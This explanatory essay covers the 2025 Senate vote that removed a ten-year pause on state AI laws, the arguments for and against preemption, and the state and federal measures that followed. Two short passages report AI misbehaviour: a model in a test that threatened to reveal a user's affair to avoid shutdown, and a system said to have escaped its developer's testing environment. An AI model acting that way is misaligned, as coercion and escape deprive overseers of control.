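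He then withdrew the Blackburn–Cruz text and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call, which ran from 4:09 to 4:24 a.m., according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the pause, with Cruz in the majority.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the pause. He did not speak in the short debate on the amendment. Two days earlier he had said that his decision not to seek reelection gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", and he later voted against H.R. 1 as a whole. He had less reason than most Republicans to follow his party, but none of this shows why he wanted to keep it.

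### What the 99–1 vote measured

Fifty-two Republicans voted to remove the pause, but far fewer had publicly opposed it. In *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, Andrews counted four Republican senators, including Blackburn, who had objected loudly from the start. Hawley had also told Axios that he wanted to regulate AI. Collins cosponsored the amendment, and the Congressional Record lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as another Republican cosponsor. These groups may overlap, so between four and seven Republicans are known to have had objections of their own.

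That was still probably enough, because four Republicans could complete a majority if every Democrat voted to strike the pause. With Blackburn's support, Cruz might have limited Republican opposition to three senators and kept the pause on a tied vote. His claim that the deal would have passed "easily" is hard to check, but the deal could plausibly have passed narrowly. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the pause, said afterward that hours before the vote the pause had looked as if it might survive.

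Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, Republicans had little to gain by defending the moratorium. Cruz told the Senate that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter", and he had stopped asking them to support it. He had also withdrawn the compromise, which left the ten-year version in the bill. A senator who would have accepted five years with exemptions could consistently vote to remove that version.

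Republicans also wanted to finish the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene and other House members were threatening to oppose it if the AI clause remained, and the House had passed the first version by a single vote. Blackburn ended her speech by urging senators to pass the bill and go home for Independence Day.

The vote is even weaker evidence of opposition to preemption in general. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), Blackburn defended the states' right to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety, voice and likeness, and privacy. Cantwell said that removing the pause would allow senators to work on a national framework. Both objected to blocking state laws before federal ones were in place. Almost no senator would defend the ten-year pause on the record after the deal had collapsed, but the tally doesn't show how many would have supported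 a shorter pause or a federal law that replaced state rules.

The Senate passed H.R. 1 51–50 at about noon on 1 July 2025, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version, which had no restriction on state AI laws, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

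## What were the arguments for and against, and how have they fared since?

The Senate vote decided what went into H.R. 1, but not whether Congress should override state AI laws. Both sides still make much the same arguments, and events have tested some of their 2025 predictions.

### The case for one set of rules

The supporters' best argument was that companies would struggle to comply with conflicting state rules. A company that offers an AI model online can't easily keep it out of Colorado or build a separate version for Illinois. If the states' requirements differ, the company has to track them all or follow the strictest one everywhere. If it follows the strictest, a single large state sets the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. California was the obvious candidate because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's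 *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

Representative Obernolte and Adam Thierer made this case mainly on behalf of small firms, but large firms wanted the moratorium too. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass it. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, also backed it.

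Supporters often cited the roughly 1,000 AI bills that state legislators had introduced in 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, later counted 1,134 bills introduced that year and 131 enacted. The supporters' figure was about right, but only about one in nine bills became law.

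State AI laws can differ without conflicting. If one state requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and another requires an assessment of hiring software, a company can obey both. Supporters needed to show which state laws were incompatible or expensive to follow together, which they couldn't do by counting bills. A small firm would still struggle to read 131 new laws in a year.

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so nearly the whole estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity.

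The second argument was competition with China, the subject of the hearing where Senator Cruz first raised a ten-year pause. Supporters argued that state rules slow American developers while their Chinese rivals carry on. This argument is stronger for laws on how companies train and test their models, because those laws burden most the developers that a state's courts can easily reach, and most of those are American. It is weaker for a law on the use of AI in hiring, which applies equally to an employer who uses a Chinese model. The House moratorium covered both kinds of law.

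Supporters also wanted to give Congress time to write one national law. Governor Polis of Colorado was their most useful Democratic ally on this point, though he favored a pause of two to four years. That would have expired soon enough to put pressure on Congress, whereas companies that preferred no rules would have had little reason to help write a law during a ten-year pause.

### Was the Internet Tax Freedom Act a precedent?

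Cruz, like Thierer, compared the pause with the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which shows that Congress can hold back the states while a new industry grows. But the act's original moratorium lasted three years rather than ten. It also let states that already taxed internet access continue to do so, whereas the House moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing existing AI laws.

The 1998 act was also much narrower than the AI moratorium, which would have restricted state regulation of AI. The act barred taxes on internet access, taxes that singled out online commerce, and taxation of the same sale by more than one state. States lost some revenue but could still prosecute online fraud or protect children on the internet.

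Online commerce grew enormously under the internet tax moratorium that Cruz cited as a precedent, though it is hard to say how much of that growth the moratorium caused. Congress also kept extending it, made it permanent in 2016, and ended the exemption for older state taxes in 2020, so anyone who doubted that the AI moratorium would end on schedule could cite it too.

### Who opposed it

The 40 attorneys general who signed the joint letter of May 2025 came from 37 states, the District of Columbia and two territories. In early June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states sent their own letter. They were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. The signers made up under 4 percent of the country's state legislators, so the even party split matters more than the total.

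In late June, 17 Republican governors (2025) asked the leaders of both chambers to strip the provision from the bill. They were harder for Senate Republicans to dismiss because they praised the rest of H.R. 1 and shared Trump's aim of "American AI dominance". The group included Bill Lee of Tennessee, Senator Blackburn's state, but not the governors of Texas or Florida.

Several advocacy groups, including Encode, Common Sense Media and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), organized coalitions against the moratorium. Ilana Beller of the consumer group Public Citizen called the provision "a thinly veiled gift to Big Tech companies" in the group's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. Not all opponents objected to preemption itself. ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, said preemption of "a targeted set of state AI laws" was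 open to debate if it came with a federal framework.

### Three different objections

The governors objected mainly on grounds of federalism, the division of power between the states and the national government. They called the states "laboratories of democracy", meaning that one state can try a rule and others can copy it if it works. Their examples were Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's AI disclosure law.

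The governors overstated the clause's effect when they wrote in their 27 June letter that it would strip states of the right to regulate AI "in any way". Cruz had by then revised the Senate pause to bind only states that took new broadband money. Federalism is also a weak objection to preemption in general, since Congress sets national rules for many products sold across state lines, but it has more force against a pause with no national rules behind it. The governors made this point too, complaining that states would have to wait for "some as-yet-unwritten regulations".

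Attorneys general and child safety groups were more concerned with harms already happening, such as scams, explicit deepfakes and chatbots that mislead customers. Even if courts had eventually ruled that the clause spared general consumer protection laws, the attorneys general would have had to argue the point first, delaying help for the people they were trying to protect.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, objected for a different reason in a New York Times essay on 5 June 2025. He took seriously the worries about inconsistent state laws and about China, but called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that nobody could predict what it would do in ten. To show that the risks were real, he described a test in which one of Anthropic's own models threatened to expose a user's affair to avoid being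 shut down.

Amodei instead proposed a federal transparency standard that would require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they test for serious dangers and what they do to reduce them before release. He accepted that such a standard could replace state laws once Congress adopted it. Anthropic already published a policy of this kind, so the standard would have been easier for it to meet than for competitors that did not. But the argument doesn't depend on his motives. If a technology changes within a couple of years, a legislature that can't respond for ten is badly placed to deal with it, whether state or federal.

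Congress has since moved toward his view of the risk. In July 2026 Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an advanced AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment as a reason to require public reporting from the largest developers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

### What the states did with their freedom

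On 29 September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers of frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose AI systems) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December. Both laws apply specifically to AI and rely on civil penalties, so the House moratorium would almost certainly have blocked them.

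The California and New York laws are fairly good evidence against the worst fears about conflicting state rules. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that brought New York's bill closer to California's. New York still has its own requirements, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but a developer that meets that deadline will ordinarily meet California's longer one too. The remaining differences mean some extra paperwork for a handful of very large companies.

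Supporters of the moratorium can also point to laws in other states. Connecticut passed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026. CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. By June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warnings, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a lighter law in May 2026. Advocates of federalism would say the state corrected its own mistake without Congress, though it was also facing lawsuits by then, including one from the federal government.

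### The defense bill and the executive order

Republicans tried again within five months of the Senate vote. On 19 November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing AI laws. House leaders considered adding it to the defense authorization bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. The Byrd rule doesn't apply to that bill, but Republicans would have needed Democratic votes to get it through the Senate. They never published an agreed text to compare with the 2025 clause, and by early December they had given up on using that bill.

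On 11 December 2025, Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD money left over after they have paid to build their broadband networks.

The order's reach was less certain than the House moratorium's. It didn't suspend any state law, and the administration had to choose which laws to challenge. It set no end date and created no federal protections to replace those laws. Its broadband condition resembled the Senate pause, which Congress had voted to remove. Senator Cantwell had warned in June 2025 that the Commerce Department might use existing broadband grants to control state AI laws, and the order attempted something close to that.

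An executive order can't override a state statute by itself. The government has to persuade a court that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote within days that the president lacked authority to "eliminate" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's act, but the state replaced it before any court ruled.

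The Federal Trade Commission tried a related approach on 1 July 2026, seven weeks after Colorado had replaced its act, by seeking comments on a policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. As of late November, neither the commission's theory nor the task force's work had led to a court ruling. The order may have pushed Colorado toward a lighter law, but it had not given companies the single set of rules they wanted.

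### A national law in exchange

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The most serious attempt to write one came from Obernolte, who had helped write the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Unlike the moratorium, their discussion draft of 4 June offered the states and the public something in return for preemption.

Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The word "specifically" avoids the 2025 dispute over whether a general fraud law "regulates" AI. The draft also protects general laws and common law without the conditions that made the 2025 exceptions hard to use. States could continue to regulate the sale and use of AI, so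 Colorado's rules on automated decisions would survive. The three-year term is within the range Polis had favored.

In exchange, frontier model developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists further duties, including reporting critical incidents within 15 days, undergoing outside audits and protecting whistleblowers. Violations of the transparency rules could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could seek court orders against companies.

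Much of this is similar to Amodei's proposal and even closer to SB 53, which uses the same revenue threshold, definition of catastrophic harm and 15-day deadline. That supports the governors' claim that states can work out rules for the rest of the country to adopt. If the moratorium had passed, California could have enacted SB 53 but not enforced it, and Congress would have had much less reason to start from it.

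The exchange was uneven, however. The draft would bar state laws on the development of any AI model, while its main federal duties would apply only to the most powerful ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office confirming that the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The federal reports would cover a model's intended uses and risks, but the sponsors' summary lists no equivalent disclosure about training data. Auditors would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had audited. The audit requirement would expire after three years, along with the bar on state laws.

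ARI opposed the draft. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the bill would turn a floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. A year earlier he had been willing to debate targeted preemption in return for a federal framework, which is roughly what Obernolte and Trahan were offering. The two positions are consistent if he thought their framework was too weak. But his objection that a ceiling stops states from responding to new harms applies to almost any preemptive law, however strong its federal rules.

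The sponsors narrowed the bill before introducing it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It would bar new state obligations on AI developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, where it creates federal duties. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes this as matching preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies". The bill would also let the federal government restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. Its sponsors included Scott Peters, the California Democrat who thought in 2025 that a ten-year moratorium was too long.

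LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees, including Energy and Commerce. So far, the record favors those who doubted that Congress would act quickly. If the House moratorium had become law in July 2025, it would still have more than eight years to run in December 2026, with no national law to replace the state rules it had blocked. Obernolte could answer that a moratorium would have made Democrats more eager to negotiate a federal law. Nobody can test that now, but the public would have had to rely on those negotiations succeeding.

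After the November 2026 elections, Democrats are due to control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text still to come. It calls for "floor preemption", under which federal rules would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

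A federal floor would address Carson's complaint about a ceiling. But supporters of the 2025 moratorium would lose most of what they wanted from it, because companies would still have to follow stricter rules in states like California. In July, Obernolte's office presented the bill as "a uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations, and Peters praised it on the same grounds. It will be hard for them to make that case for a bill that lets every state set stricter rules.
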